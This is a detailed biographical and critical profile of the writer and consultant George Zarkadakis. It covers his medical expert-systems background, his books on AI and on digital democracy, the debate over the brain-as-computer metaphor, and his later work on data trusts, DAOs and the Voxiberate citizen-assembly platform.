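# George Zarkadakis: engineer, science writer and digital technology consultant

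## Who is George Zarkadakis, and how did he come to write about AI?

George Zarkadakis is a Greek-born writer and consultant based in Britain. He has a doctorate in artificial intelligence in medicine and has written two books on AI for general readers. *In Our Own Image* (2015) covers the history of the idea of AI and its possible future, and *Cyber Republic* (2020) is about democracy in an age of intelligent machines. He has also worked as a science journalist, founded a popular science magazine, written novels and plays, and advised companies on digital technology.

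Most of the public information about his career comes from short biographies of the kind that authors and publishers supply, few of them dated. By May 2015 he had worked for the European Commission, the British Council, the computer maker Silicon Graphics and the European Bioinformatics Institute, a research centre that keeps public databases of biological data, according to the speaker's biography in Watershed's event listing, *Will Artificial Intelligence Save or Destroy Us?* (2015). BookBrowse's *George Zarkadakis*, a publisher's biography last updated in 2016, adds the consultancy Accenture. The World Economic Forum's *George Zarkadakis* lists him at about that time as a digital lead at the advisory firm Towers Watson, which became part of Willis Towers Watson in January 2016. He was leading that company's British consulting practice on the future of work when SNF Dialogues' *George Zarkadakis*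 introduced him as a speaker, some time after *Cyber Republic* appeared in September 2020. In June 2021 Europaforum (2021) listed him as chief technology officer of Cordial, an online marketplace for knowledge, and senior fellow of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. The Atlantic Council's *George Zarkadakis* now lists him as a former fellow.

### Education

Zarkadakis took his doctorate at City University, London (now City St George's, University of London), according to the Atlantic Council. The other biographies don't name the university. Several also shorten his subject from AI in medicine to "Artificial Intelligence". The medical part matters because AI in medicine was a field of its own, with its own problems of patient data and of persuading doctors.

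None of the biographies gives the title, year or supervisor of his doctoral thesis, or mentions a first degree. In June 2021 Europaforum credited him with more than 25 years in consulting, media and marketing, so he was working in those fields by 1996 at the latest. If he finished the doctorate before starting that work, it dates from the mid-1990s or earlier, but it could be later if he studied while working.

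### What AI in medicine meant at City

In those years the phrase usually meant a knowledge-based system, or expert system, which is a program that reasons from facts and rules supplied by human experts. *Medical Expert Systems*, an overview of the field, divides such a program into two parts. The knowledge base holds the doctors' expertise in coded form, and the "inference engine" applies that knowledge to reach a conclusion. This lets a programmer correct the medical knowledge without changing the inference engine, and in principle replace it with knowledge from another specialty.

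Many systems stored their knowledge as if–then rules. The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics for severe infections. It started from a rule that summed up its task: if the patient has an organism that needs treatment, then work out the best treatment. To check the "if" part, the program looked for other rules that could help settle it, then for rules that could help settle the conditions of those rules, and so on backwards until it reached something a doctor could type in, such as a laboratory result.

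Medical rules are seldom certain, so MYCIN attached a number between −1 and 1 to each conclusion. If one rule supported a diagnosis with a strength of 0.6 and another supported it with 0.5, the program combined them as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The second rule closed half the gap between 0.6 and certainty.

*The interpretation of data in intensive care medicine* (Chelsom, 1990) is a thesis by another City student. Because the year of Zarkadakis's doctorate is unknown, it can only illustrate the kind of research that students there were doing at around the likely time. Chelsom worked in the university's Research Centre for Measurement and Information in Medicine. He started from the premise that intensive care produced a fast-growing amount of data on every patient, and that clinicians would need knowledge-based systems to cope with it.

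In his thesis, Chelsom sorted earlier medical systems into three generations. The first reasoned in an ad hoc way from surface knowledge, meaning simple links between a finding and a disease. It included MYCIN, CASNET (a program for glaucoma) and INTERNIST-1 (which aimed to cover much of internal medicine). The second tried to capture deeper knowledge of its subject. The third, then recent, returned to surface knowledge but reasoned from it more rigorously and used it as a base for deeper knowledge.

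His own program diagnosed acid-base disorders and low blood oxygen. Acid-base diagnosis suits a computer rather well. The lungs remove carbon dioxide, which makes blood acid, and the kidneys regulate bicarbonate, which counteracts the acid. When one fails, the other tends to compensate, so a set of readings may fit several explanations. If a patient's blood is too acid and holds too much carbon dioxide, a program of this type first turns the numbers into categories such as "low" and "high". It then raises the degree of belief assigned to a general hypothesis (the blood is too acid) and moves on to narrower ones (the lungs are at fault, or the kidneys, or both), adjusting each as further readings come in.

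Chelsom controlled these steps with a blackboard architecture, in which the separate parts of the program share one working area. Each part reads what is there and, when it can, adds a result for the others to use. He also wrote an editor for entering medical knowledge, and then tested whether the tools would work on a different problem by applying them to hyperlipidaemia, an excess of fats in the blood. In his evaluations, the system performed at a level comparable to an expert clinician in both areas.

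That is a good result for two narrow and well-understood problems. Some such programs were in successful clinical use, but *Medical Expert Systems* describes these as a small fraction of those available, and attributes this to slow response times and the difficulty of evaluating the programs. Research at City continued. Kalogeropoulos (1999) was still working on critical care nine years after Chelsom, and an early chapter of *An Intelligent Clinical Information Management Support System* covers how a knowledge-based system should handle uncertainty and incomplete information.

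Medical AI has changed a great deal since then. Many current systems learn from large collections of examples, whereas older ones depended on rules written by people. In *AI in healthcare*, Mundell (2026) writes that AI for analysing medical images arrived in the 2010s and that the rapid move from concept to deployment came in the past five years. If Zarkadakis's doctorate does date from the 1990s, he learned the subject well before either development.

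### The magazine and the journalism

By 2015, his biographies introduced him first as a science writer. They devote more space to science communication (explaining science to the public through journalism, books, broadcasts and events) than to research.

The Atlantic Council credits Zarkadakis with founding "the most successful popular science magazine in Southeast Europe", but its profile does not give the magazine's name, country or dates. It also provides no circulation or sales figures, which would be needed to compare magazines across the region's many countries and languages. The publishers' biographies from 2015 and 2016 mention his employers but not the magazine, and none of the biographies mentions an editorship in Britain. It is plausible that he started a popular science magazine in the region, but the claim that it was the most successful rests on a single sentence in the Atlantic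 Council profile.

His journalism is easier to trace, at least by outlet. In 2016 BookBrowse listed the *Daily Telegraph*, the *Huffington Post* and *Aeon*, an online magazine of essays. Penguin's *George Zarkadakis* lists *Aeon* and the *Washington Post*, and matches the 2015 Watershed biography almost word for word, except that it also calls him "well-connected". The Atlantic Council has the longest list, with the *Guardian*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *Harvard Business Review* as well as the *Telegraph* and the *Huffington Post*. The two business titles appear only in this later profile, written when he was already advising companies on AI and work.

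HuffPost, one of these outlets, has an author page for him, which confirms that he wrote for it. The page dates from 2016 or later, since it describes him as digital lead of Willis Towers Watson. For the other outlets, the biographies don't give the titles or number of his articles, so it is unclear whether he contributed regularly or published a single essay.

Accounts of his television work are even vaguer. The Atlantic Council says he has written extensively for television, and Penguin says he has appeared on the History Channel, but neither names a programme. His radio work is better documented. The Californian station KPFA lists an interview with him on its programme *Letters and Politics*, under the title *Artificial Intelligence*, from before *In Our Own Image* was published in the United States.

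### The French knighthood

Nearly all the biographies mention that France has given Zarkadakis a knighthood. France has several orders of merit, each with its own ranks. One of the ranks is *chevalier*, or knight, which does not carry the title "Sir". Dartmouth's *Professor Kritzman*, a notice about an American scholar of French, gives the ranks of one order, the Order of Academic Palms, as *chevalier*, *officier* and *commandeur*, in ascending order. Napoleon I founded that order in 1808.

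The biographies do not name the order that admitted Zarkadakis or give the year, but he had received the honour by May 2015, when Watershed mentioned it. They also differ on who gave it and why. Penguin says the French government gave it for services to science communication. SNF Dialogues names the French President and adds education to the reasons. The Atlantic Council attributes it to his international work on citizen engagement with science, and TU Wien's *George Zarkadakis*, a speaker's page at Vienna's technical university, attributes it to work on the public understanding of science. These are probably loose descriptions of a single award. They agree that he earned it by bringing science to the public, so it relates more to the magazine and his journalism than to his research or consulting.

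### Fiction, and the turn to AI

Zarkadakis also writes fiction. The Atlantic Council credits him with several novels, poetry and plays, and the World Economic Forum calls him a novelist and playwright. None of the biographies gives the title, publisher, date or original language of any of this work.

His fiction helps to explain what sort of book he wrote about AI. None of the biographies includes his own account of why he took up the subject. Those from the World Economic Forum and HuffPost come closest, saying that he is interested in where science and the humanities meet and that he explored this in *In Our Own Image*. Both describe it as a book about artificial intelligence, literature, philosophy and neuroscience. As a novelist with a doctorate in AI, he had an obvious reason to combine these subjects, and by 2015 he had also spent years writing for non-scientists.

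The British e-book came out on 5 March 2015, according to Penguin's catalogue entry for *In Our Own Image* (2015). Two months later Zarkadakis gave a public talk on its themes at Watershed, an arts centre in Bristol. The talk began with ancient myths and *Frankenstein*, then covered AI technology and its connections with neurology and consciousness. He also discussed how AI might affect politics and the economy, and whether machines would take over the world.

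He was also an invited speaker at later events, including the ones in Vienna and at SNF Dialogues, a discussion series of the Stavros Niarchos Foundation, a Greek philanthropic organisation. The Atlantic Council says he has also organised numerous public events around the world on science and science policy, but it does not name any. By the time of the SNF event, after September 2020, his emphasis had moved towards work and business. SNF Dialogues quotes him calling for people to treat AI as "a multiplier of human productivity and intelligence", and as an opportunity they should not fear.

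## What do his books argue about AI and society?

In *In Our Own Image*, Zarkadakis asks why people have wanted to build thinking machines for so long, and whether such machines could have minds. In *Cyber Republic*, published five years later, he largely takes capable machines for granted and asks who should own them and how citizens could use them to govern themselves. He has since returned to both subjects in short journal pieces.

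### From cave art to computers

The first book begins in prehistory. According to Kirkus Reviews, Zarkadakis argues that early humans became aware of their own minds, realised that their companions were thinking too, and then took it for granted that animals, trees and even lifeless objects had human attributes. Worshippers of a religious totem already saw it as an object with a mind. Zarkadakis follows this idea through Pygmalion (the sculptor in Greek myth whose statue comes to life), the golems of Jewish legend, medieval mechanical automata and *Frankenstein*, and on to films from *Metropolis* (1927) to *Her*. He concludes from this history that a fascination with AI is "hardwired into the human psyche", in the words of Penguin's summary.

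He also traces his interest to the science fiction film *Forbidden Planet*, which he watched as a child and which he writes "changed my life forever". His biographies don't mention this.

The evidence for the "hardwired" claim is thin. The reviewer for the *New York Journal of Books* objected that Zarkadakis bases a theory of how the mind evolved on a few artefacts, such as 40,000-year-old cave paintings, and repeatedly presents conjecture as fact. Publishers Weekly (2016) was much more favourable, calling the book the most comprehensive history of AI for the digital age, but noted the lack of non-Western perspectives, particularly Japan's influence on cybernetic thought. That gap matters more than the reviewer suggested, because a claim about the human psyche in general needs evidence from more than one tradition, and the myths, novels and films that the reviewers list are nearly all Western.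 They do support the more modest claim that Western culture has imagined artificial people for a very long time.

The Schlow library's catalogue lists the other two parts of the book as "The mind problem" and "Ada in Wonderland". The second title refers to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about programming Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer. Zarkadakis also covers George Boole, whose algebra of true and false underlies digital circuits, and Alan Turing, who in 1936 defined what it means to compute something.

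### Could a machine be conscious?

According to Kirkus's reviewer, Zarkadakis leans towards the view that the mind is an emergent property of living tissue, meaning one that the whole system has but its separate parts don't. On this view, billions of connected neurons think together, though no single neuron does. Many people believe instead that the mind is immaterial, and Zarkadakis asks how, if they are right, anyone could build a material computer with a soul.

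Reviewers disagreed about what he thinks this means for machines. In Kirkus's account, whatever the brain's neurons and connections can accomplish "will eventually emerge from the right software". The *New York Journal of Books* reviewer wrote that Zarkadakis believes a conscious machine is possible, but admits that computer programming cannot produce one and suggests that studying the brain may show how to make one.

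In a sentence the second reviewer quotes from chapter 15, Zarkadakis writes, "Abstract symbolic reasoning cannot provide meaning on its own." The medical expert systems of his doctoral field used symbolic reasoning, and their symbols meant something only to the doctors who read them. He then discusses non-algorithmic approaches, though only lightly, in the reviewer's opinion. He probably meant that hand-written rules cannot produce a mind, but that machines that work more like brains might.

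AI has since moved a long way from hand-written rules. The programmers of an artificial neural network write a procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numerical connections until the network's outputs fit the training examples. The trained network is still an algorithm running on ordinary chips, so its abilities don't settle whether an algorithm could be conscious.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) challenges the assumption that computation is a sufficient basis for consciousness, and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks that AI as people now build it will probably not become conscious, but that the chances improve the more closely it resembles a brain or a living thing. The *New York Journal of Books* attributed a similar position to Zarkadakis in 2016. Seth's condition may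 be harder to meet, though. If a mind emerges from the way neurons are organised, engineers might copy that organisation in another material, but this won't be enough if a mind depends on being alive.

Seth made the case for general readers in *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, a Noema essay that won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize (Gardels, 2026, *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*). He also explains why mistakes about machine consciousness would be harmful. People who believe that their AI companions have feelings are easier to exploit, and a society that gives rights to AI systems may be unable to turn them off.

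### Will AI save or destroy us?

The British subtitle is *Will artificial intelligence save or destroy us?*, and the American one is *Savior or Destroyer?* Zarkadakis seems to answer that people will change along with their machines. Publishers Weekly quotes his closing prediction of a future in which "post-humanism will have morphed into trans-humanism". Transhumanism aims to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Posthumanism is a looser term for ways of thinking that no longer put human beings at the centre. The reviewer found the prediction convincing and added that the romance with AI will present humans with a daunting dilemma.

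He has been more definite about the danger of extinction. In a short video for Business Insider, Yates's *This scientist thinks Elon Musk is wrong about the threat of artificial intelligence*, he explains why he disagrees with Musk, who in 2014 called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat. The accompanying text includes his conclusion but not his reasons. He might think that machines will never have dangerous goals, that people will be able to control them, or that the danger is too far off to matter, and each claim would need different evidence.

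The *New York Journal of Books* reviewer looked for such evidence in the book and found little. The reviewer objected in particular that Zarkadakis claims thinking machines will be more intelligent, more perfect and more moral than people without defining intelligence, consciousness, perfection or morality. The objection is serious because readers can't judge whether a machine is "more moral" without knowing what would count. The review still recommends the book, "with reservations", for its philosophy and culture. Zarkadakis doesn't appear to have answered the review in print.

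### Six metaphors for the mind

The best-known use of *In Our Own Image* is in *The empty brain*, a 2016 essay in the magazine *Aeon* that argues against much of what AI researchers believe. In it, Robert Epstein, an American psychologist and former editor-in-chief of *Psychology Today*, credits Zarkadakis with describing six metaphors that people have used over the past 2,000 years to explain human intelligence. Epstein retells them as follows.

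| Period | Technology | Explanation of the mind |
|---|---|---|
| Antiquity | Clay | A god shaped people from clay or dirt and gave them its spirit |
| From the 3rd century BCE | Hydraulic engineering | The flow of fluids in the body, the "humours", accounts for physical and mental life |
| From the 1500s | Springs and gears | People are complex machines, and thinking arises from small motions in the brain |
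| 1700s | Electricity and chemistry | Intelligence has an electrical or chemical basis |
| Mid-1800s | Telegraph | The brain resembles a telegraph |
| From the 1940s | Computer | The brain is hardware and thoughts are software |

Epstein argues from this list that each metaphor reflected the most advanced thinking of its time, and that people will eventually drop the computer metaphor as they dropped all the earlier ones. Five failed comparisons are a reason for caution about the sixth, but they don't show what is wrong with it, so the history alone doesn't support his conclusion.

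Epstein therefore adds direct arguments. In one classroom exercise, he asks a student to draw a dollar bill from memory, then again while looking at one. The first drawing is always much worse, though the student has seen thousands of dollar bills. Epstein infers that the brain holds no stored picture of the bill, and that experience has changed the brain so that the student can partly relive seeing one. His other main example is catching a fly ball in baseball. A player who worked like a computer would estimate the force and angle of the hit, model the ball's path and run to the predicted landing point. According to research that Epstein cites, real players just keep moving so that the ball stays in a constant visual relationship to the background. He describes this method as free of "computations, representations and algorithms".

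The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit published a point-by-point and rather rude reply, *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016). He argues that the fielder's rule is clearly an algorithm, and an elegant one, because it tells the player what to do at each moment. He also notes that he could roughly draw a dollar bill but not a crystal of fletcherite, a mineral he has never seen. Something in his brain must account for the difference, and he sees no reason not to call it stored information. A memory doesn't have to be stored in one place. Artificial neural networks spread what they have learned across many connections, and damaging some of those connections doesn't erase the whole memory.

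Much of this dispute depends on what "computer" means. Shallit means anything that can store and process information, and he accepts that a modern digital machine may be a poor model of how the brain does this. His argument is stronger under that broad definition, because even a bad drawing from memory requires information about the bill. But the definition explains little about how brains work. *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, a New York Times opinion piece on Shallit's side, concedes that nobody knows whether brains are analogue, digital or a mix of the two.

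Other critics have found different faults with the metaphor. Brette (2026), in *Brains beyond computers*, objects that people make machines for a purpose, using knowledge and planning, whereas no one designed the brain. Abrahams (2018), in *The historical context of the computer metaphor of the brain*, draws directly on Zarkadakis's book. She argues that people invent machines to take over human work, so it is unsurprising that the results resemble ours. A calculator and a person can produce the right sum by entirely different methods. She also warns that talk of "hard-wiring" makes behaviour sound fixed from birth, notably in newspaper stories about men's and women's brains. The same warning applies to Penguin's phrase about a fascination hardwired into the psyche.

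Abrahams also reports Zarkadakis as saying that the theory of humours was compelling because it emerged at the same time as hydraulic engineering, but the dates seem to conflict with this. She dates Hippocrates, who taught the theory, to about 460–370 BCE, and Epstein dates the invention of hydraulic engineering to the 3rd century BCE, at least 70 years after Hippocrates died. If both dates are right, the technology may have helped the theory to spread, but it can't have inspired it. The theory also came before the machines in a later case, when the physician Galen held that people were hydraulic automata and builders then made water-powered figures to prove it. Descartes is another awkward example, since he thought the body was a machine but assigned reason to an immaterial soul.

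The biologist Matthew Cobb makes the general point in *The Idea of the Brain*, his history of brain science. According to "Peak Brain" in the Los Angeles Review of Books, he cautions that new machines and new theories influence each other. Machine learning, for example, took some of its inspiration from the brain.

Epstein also concludes that no one will ever live on by downloading their mind to a computer. He argues that each brain changes in its own way with experience, so even a complete snapshot of its 86 billion neurons would mean nothing outside the body that produced it. Epstein took his history from Zarkadakis, who thinks conscious machines are possible. Their positions are partly compatible, because someone can reject the idea that the mind is software and still expect engineers to build a mind by other means.

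### The diagnosis in *Cyber Republic*

*Cyber Republic* is about institutions. MIT Press published it with a foreword by Don Tapscott, a Canadian business writer known for his work on blockchains. According to the chapter list in the University of Patras library's catalogue, Zarkadakis starts with the tension between democracy and liberalism, then covers thinking machines, a world without work, machines "at the helm" and a new world order. He then turns to his remedies, which are citizen assemblies, "AI for good", "the web of everything" and a more democratic AI economy.

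Zarkadakis bases his political diagnosis partly on surveys. The Kirkus review of *Cyber Republic* quotes him as writing that more than half of people in liberal democracies are disillusioned with their political system. He adds that 54% believe their voice has no impact on political decisions, and that nearly two-thirds think their government doesn't act in their interest. These figures are good evidence of distrust, but they don't show whether its cause is the design of elections, the state of the economy or something else, and the right remedy depends on the cause.

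Zarkadakis connects the distrust with economics. According to the publisher's summary, digital technology has made a new group of entrepreneurs enormously rich, and automation could make the economy a zero-sum game, in which the owners of capital gain what workers lose. Suppose a firm pays £60 of every £100 it earns to its workers and £40 to its owners. If machines replace half the workers at little cost, and the total stays at £100, the workers get £30 and the owners £70. In practice automation usually also increases total output, so workers as a group can earn more even as their share shrinks. Whether they do depends on how fast new jobs appear and on who owns the machines, which is why much of his solution concerns ownership.

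### How a citizen assembly works

His main political proposal is the citizen assembly, a group of randomly chosen citizens who study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers usually choose the members through two lotteries. They might first invite 20,000 random households and then, if 1,000 people volunteer, draw 100 of them so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. In a country where 30% of adults are over 60, about 30 of the members would be over 60.

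The members then meet over several weekends. They hear from experts and campaigners on different sides, question them, and discuss the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators. At the end they vote on recommendations, which the government or parliament can usually accept or ignore. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 had 99 citizens and a chair. In 2017 it recommended changing the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion, and about 66% of voters chose to repeal it in a referendum the following year.

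The method has advantages over an ordinary election or opinion poll. Members don't need to raise money or win votes, and they learn about the subject before giving their opinions. The method also has weaknesses. Most people decline the invitation, so the volunteers may be more interested in politics than the general population, even when they match it in age and region. The organisers choose the experts, and the millions of citizens who aren't selected have no more say than before.

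Zarkadakis wants AI to assist these assemblies. According to The Living Library's summary of the book, intelligent machines "facilitate" them and help extend citizens' rights, a more limited role than governing. Software could plausibly translate between members, answer factual questions, or group thousands of comments by the argument they make. A human facilitator can manage perhaps ten people at a table, so this help would matter most if assemblies grew much larger. The title of his last full chapter, "Scaling a polis", suggests he had such growth in mind. A polis was a Greek city-state, and democratic Athens filled most of its public offices by lot.

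A program that condenses 10,000 comments into ten also determines which opinions an assembly's members see, and a small bias in the summary could change the result without anyone noticing. An assembly that relied on such a program would need to know who controlled it and have some way to check its summaries against the original comments.

### Data, ownership and blockchains

His economic proposals rely on blockchains and "cryptoeconomics". A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep, with no single owner. Cryptoeconomics is the design of rules and financial rewards, often digital tokens, that lead strangers to keep such a record accurate. The Living Library's summary presents both as a basis for new forms of democratic governance.

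A taxi service shows how this might work. On an ordinary ride-hailing platform, one company owns the software and the data about every journey and keeps the profits. On a blockchain version, drivers and passengers could earn tokens for taking part, which could entitle them to a share of the income and a vote on fares or the use of their data. If an AI company wanted the journey records to train a model, it would have to pay the people who produced them. This arrangement would address the problem Zarkadakis identifies because workers would own some of the capital.

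Tokens can be bought and sold, so if each token carries one vote, a rich investor can buy control of the service, which then looks more like a company with shareholders than a democracy. Giving each person one vote avoids this, but then the system has to verify that every account belongs to a different person, which is hard to do without a trusted authority. Seats in citizen assemblies can't be bought because they are assigned by lottery.

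Kirkus's reviewer called the book a "clear-minded critique" and a "worthy study". It has attracted less open criticism than *In Our Own Image*, although its proposals are more specific and so easier to test.

### Later papers

Zarkadakis returned to the economic argument in "Toward Emancipation Through a Regenerative Digital Economy", the closing "Last Word" column in the June 2022 issue of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. A "regenerative" economy is usually one that restores the resources it uses, so the title suggests that he had added an environmental aim to his earlier aim of fairer ownership.

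In his next paper, *The goddess and her icon*, a three-page article in the journal *AI & Society*, Zarkadakis (2024) returned to the subject of his first book. He argues that the split between software and hardware is a religious idea in modern form. When Christianity absorbed the pagan world, he writes in the abstract, gods and goddesses became saints. Believers smashed the statues that had celebrated the gods' bodies and worshipped austere, flat icons instead. In the story that replaced paganism, the soul's purpose was to annihilate the body. He sees the same story in how people now talk about algorithms and robots, with algorithms as "ghosts" that animate empty machines.

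This brings together the first and last of the six metaphors, the clay figure that receives a spirit and the computer that runs a program. It also fits the view of the mind that Kirkus attributed to him in 2016. If a mind emerges from living tissue, it isn't a separate thing that someone could put into a body or copy between machines.

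## What has he done as a consultant and founder, and what is his role now?

Zarkadakis worked for several years at Willis Towers Watson, a large insurance broker and consultancy, where he advised companies on technology and jobs. By March 2022 he had left and was running Voxiberate, a start-up that tried to build software for the citizen assemblies described in *Cyber Republic*. His last dated posts are from later that year, and his current role is unclear.

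### Early employers

Penguin and BookBrowse don't give dates or duties for the employers they name, so his early jobs are hard to put in order. He can't have worked at the European Bioinformatics Institute before it opened in the mid-1990s. Accenture took that name in 2001, but a profile might also use it for earlier work at its predecessor, Andersen Consulting.

The start-up Voxiberate credits him with "leadership positions" at Accenture, Silicon Graphics, the bioinformatics institute and Willis Towers Watson in its grant application, *Citizen Assemblies for Democracy*, which appears on Lido Nation, a website about the Cardano blockchain. The application was written to attract money and gives no job titles. It leaves out the European Commission and the British Council, where he may have had junior roles or short contracts.

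In March 2016 BookBrowse described him as a "digital transformation consultant and web entrepreneur". Digital transformation means using digital technology to change how an organisation works. BookBrowse doesn't name any web business of his.

### Willis Towers Watson

As digital lead at Towers Watson, he belonged to its communications and change management practice, according to the World Economic Forum's author page. Change management means preparing staff for new systems and ways of working. He had probably joined before the January 2016 merger. He later headed the future-of-work practice. The trade website Insurance Thought Leadership lists his territory in that post as Western Europe as well as Britain, and also lists him as director of the firm's digital incubator. These profiles don't include the number of people he managed or the names of the companies he advised.

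Willis Towers Watson's *Reimagining the London insurance market in the post-pandemic world* shows what the practice sold. The publication, apparently from autumn 2020, was a joint project with the London Market Group, which represents London's specialist insurers and brokers. It lists Zarkadakis as a contact but credits no author, so he may not have written any of it.

The consultants ran focus groups with business leaders about their experience of lockdown. The leaders were pleasantly surprised by how well the market had kept trading, but found that younger staff had trouble building networks from home. One of them remarked that "one person's flexibility is another person's 17-hour day". The firm then drew up a 100-day plan for companies whose staff would work partly at home:

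- On day 1, the company puts an executive in charge.
- By day 20, it has asked employees what worked during lockdown and checked its equipment.
- From day 21 to day 50, it breaks the jobs in a trial group into tasks and redesigns them, allowing for what AI and other software could take over.
- From day 51 to day 80, it tries out the new arrangement.
- By day 100, it has judged the results and asked the board to extend the plan.

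Under such a plan, a claims handler who spends half the day copying details between systems might leave that work to software and spend more time talking to customers.

To show that a good "employee experience" pays, the report compares the 30 companies that did best on it with the wider stock market. An investment of $1,000 in those companies in 2002 would have grown to $9,000 by 2017, compared with $2,000 for the market. This is weak evidence that treating staff well raises profits, because profitable companies can afford to treat staff better.

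In *AI in a Post-Pandemic Future*, an article for Insurance Thought Leadership, Zarkadakis argues that deep learning is finally delivering what AI researchers promised more than 60 years ago, and that a shortage of people with the right skills now holds companies back. His example is the insurance underwriter, who decides whether to cover a risk and at what price. AI can go through far more data than a person and pick out warning signs, while the underwriter judges the complex cases. But underwriters have done the job one way for decades, and few have the skills to work like this. He therefore advises insurers to worry less about choosing the best algorithm and more about putting the right people in the right roles.

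He also gives an economic reason to expect human skills to become more valuable. Once a machine can do a task, competitors soon have the same machine, as happened with insurance claims sent by smartphone. Companies must then compete on what machines can't do, such as calmly guiding a customer after an accident. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't identify for an insurer which tasks machines will remain unable to do. Before ChatGPT, when software was much worse at reading documents and holding a conversation, Zarkadakis wrote that nobody expected AI to replace human underwriters. His conclusion also suited his employer, which sold advice on staffing.

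### Data trusts and the Atlantic Council

While in this job, he also held a fellowship at the GeoTech Center, the part of the Atlantic Council that studies technology and world affairs. The earliest dated mention of the fellowship is from 12 August 2020, when the Atlantic Council held a panel on data trusts and named him as a nonresident senior fellow. Nonresident fellows usually write and speak for a think tank while working elsewhere.

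A data trust manages data on behalf of the people who produce it. Like the trustees of a pension fund, its trustees have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in the interests of the people they serve. If 50,000 people with diabetes placed their blood-sugar readings in a trust, a company that wanted to train an AI model on the readings would have to ask the trustees. They could refuse, set conditions, or charge a fee and share it among the patients.

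In *How data trusts can democratize the AI economy and accelerate innovation*, Zarkadakis (2020) urged business and government leaders to plan for data trusts. He hoped they would speed up innovation and make competition fairer, presumably because small companies could then license data that only the large platforms now hold. Data trusts have the same purpose as the tokens in *Cyber Republic*, but they rely on centuries-old trust law instead of a blockchain. However, in the Atlantic Council's description of the model, managers owe a duty to shareholders as well as to the people behind the data. The managers can't satisfy both if a buyer offers a high price for an intrusive use of the data.

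In June 2021 the Atlantic Council published his article on using decentralised digital identities to protect "smart cities", which run their services with networks of sensors and data. People with these identities keep their credentials on their own devices and reveal only the information a service needs. A resident applying for a parking permit could prove that she lives in the city without handing over her date of birth. Zarkadakis began with that month's G7 summit in Cornwall and presented the subject as part of a contest between democracies and autocracies.

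### Cordial and the move to Web3

By that month he had also joined a start-up called Cordial, where Europaforum listed him as chief technology officer. It described Cordial as a peer-to-peer marketplace for knowledge built on Web3, which suggests that people would have sold their knowledge directly to one another. Web3 is a proposed form of the internet in which users own and govern services through blockchains. Europaforum doesn't say who founded Cordial or whether it ever launched, and his Voxiberate biographies from the following year don't mention it.

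It is unclear exactly when he left Willis Towers Watson. Europaforum's biography omits the company. A profile for the 2021 SNF Nostos conference still lists him as working there and describes the firm as "currently merging with Aon", a rival broker. The two companies called off that merger in July 2021, so he may have held both jobs for a while. By March 2022, his start-up's presentation listed Willis Towers Watson among his former employers.

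### Work without managers

In July 2022 the World Economic Forum published his article *How will Web3 impact the future of work?* (2022), which explains what Web3 might mean for ordinary jobs. Greener (2022) reported in *Metaverse, DAOs to Change Future of Work, WEF Reports* that he wrote it with Ravin Jesuthasan of the consultancy Mercer. Most of the article is about the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose rules run as software on a blockchain and whose members decide by vote. If the members vote to pay a designer 500 tokens, the software makes the payment without a finance manager's approval.

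Zarkadakis and Jesuthasan expect a DAO to have three layers. A small core group coordinates the work. The second layer consists of contributors, who may be freelancers or other DAOs that provide services such as accounting. The third and largest consists of members who promote the brand or suggest ideas. The core group shares whatever is left after paying contributors and rewarding members.

They predict that such businesses will look more like cooperatives than corporations and will have lower agency costs, the costs of ensuring that managers act in the owners' interests. But a core group that runs the work and keeps the surplus does much of what managers and shareholders do now, and ordinary members with a few tokens and little time would still have to monitor it. They also say that a DAO could put job security ahead of efficiency, yet most of the individual contributors they describe would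 be paid project by project.

The authors acknowledge that DAOs had no legal status in most countries, which causes serious problems outside the digital world. A DAO may be unable to sign a lease, for example, and its members could be personally liable for its debts. The authors therefore advise companies to be cautious. A firm might start with a DAO through which customers suggest products, or let one made up of employees, suppliers and affected communities take charge of its environmental and social goals.

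### How Voxiberate was meant to work

Voxiberate aimed to fix how DAOs make decisions. In *Using AI and cryptoeconomics to facilitate citizen deliberations at scale*, his slides for a talk in Vienna, Zarkadakis (2022) called DAOs "plutocracies" because votes go with tokens and a few people hold most of them. He also cited web researcher Jakob Nielsen's "90-9-1" rule, that about 90% of an online community only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% write most of the posts. Zarkadakis blamed chat platforms such as Discord and Telegram, where DAO members hold their debates. They are probably part of the problem, but Nielsen's rule describes online communities in general, so a better debating tool might not change participation much.

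The company's June 2022 presentation, *A platform for citizen assemblies on Web3*, uses the example of a cooperative of food delivery workers that governs itself through a DAO. Some members propose putting a percentage of everyone's income into a shared life insurance fund. The platform picks 300 members at random to consider the proposal. They each take a course that an AI module adapts to them, and they can ask experts questions. They then discuss the proposal in groups, where an algorithm replaces the central human facilitator and shows participants what the others think and feel. AI also sorts the comments and combines the groups' discussions into a synthesis for the whole assembly. The assembly votes and sends its recommendation to the DAO, whose full membership decides whether to support, amend or reject it.

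Participants would earn digital tokens called Vox, with extra tokens for "good civic behaviour". A city might let them exchange the tokens for a museum pass or a tax discount. Voxiberate doesn't define good civic behaviour, but it says in its grant application that the token should encourage people towards consensus. Rewarding consensus is risky because someone who holds out against a bad proposal may be helping the assembly.

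The application proposes measuring agreement more carefully by comparing a comment's support among people with different opinions. For example, if two camps are equal in size, one comment might win 60% support in both, while another wins 100% in the first camp and 20% in the second. Both have 60% support overall, so a simple count can't distinguish them. The standard deviation across the camps is 0 percentage points for the first comment and 40 for the second, which shows that only the first has support on both sides.

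The random draw gives poorer members a fairer hearing, but it doesn't end plutocracy. Suppose ten people in a DAO of 1,000 members hold 60% of the tokens. An assembly of 100 would include only one of them on average, but if the final decision is a token vote, the ten can still reject the assembly's recommendations. Voxiberate planned software that would let a DAO release money based on an assembly's deliberations, which would give assemblies power over spending.

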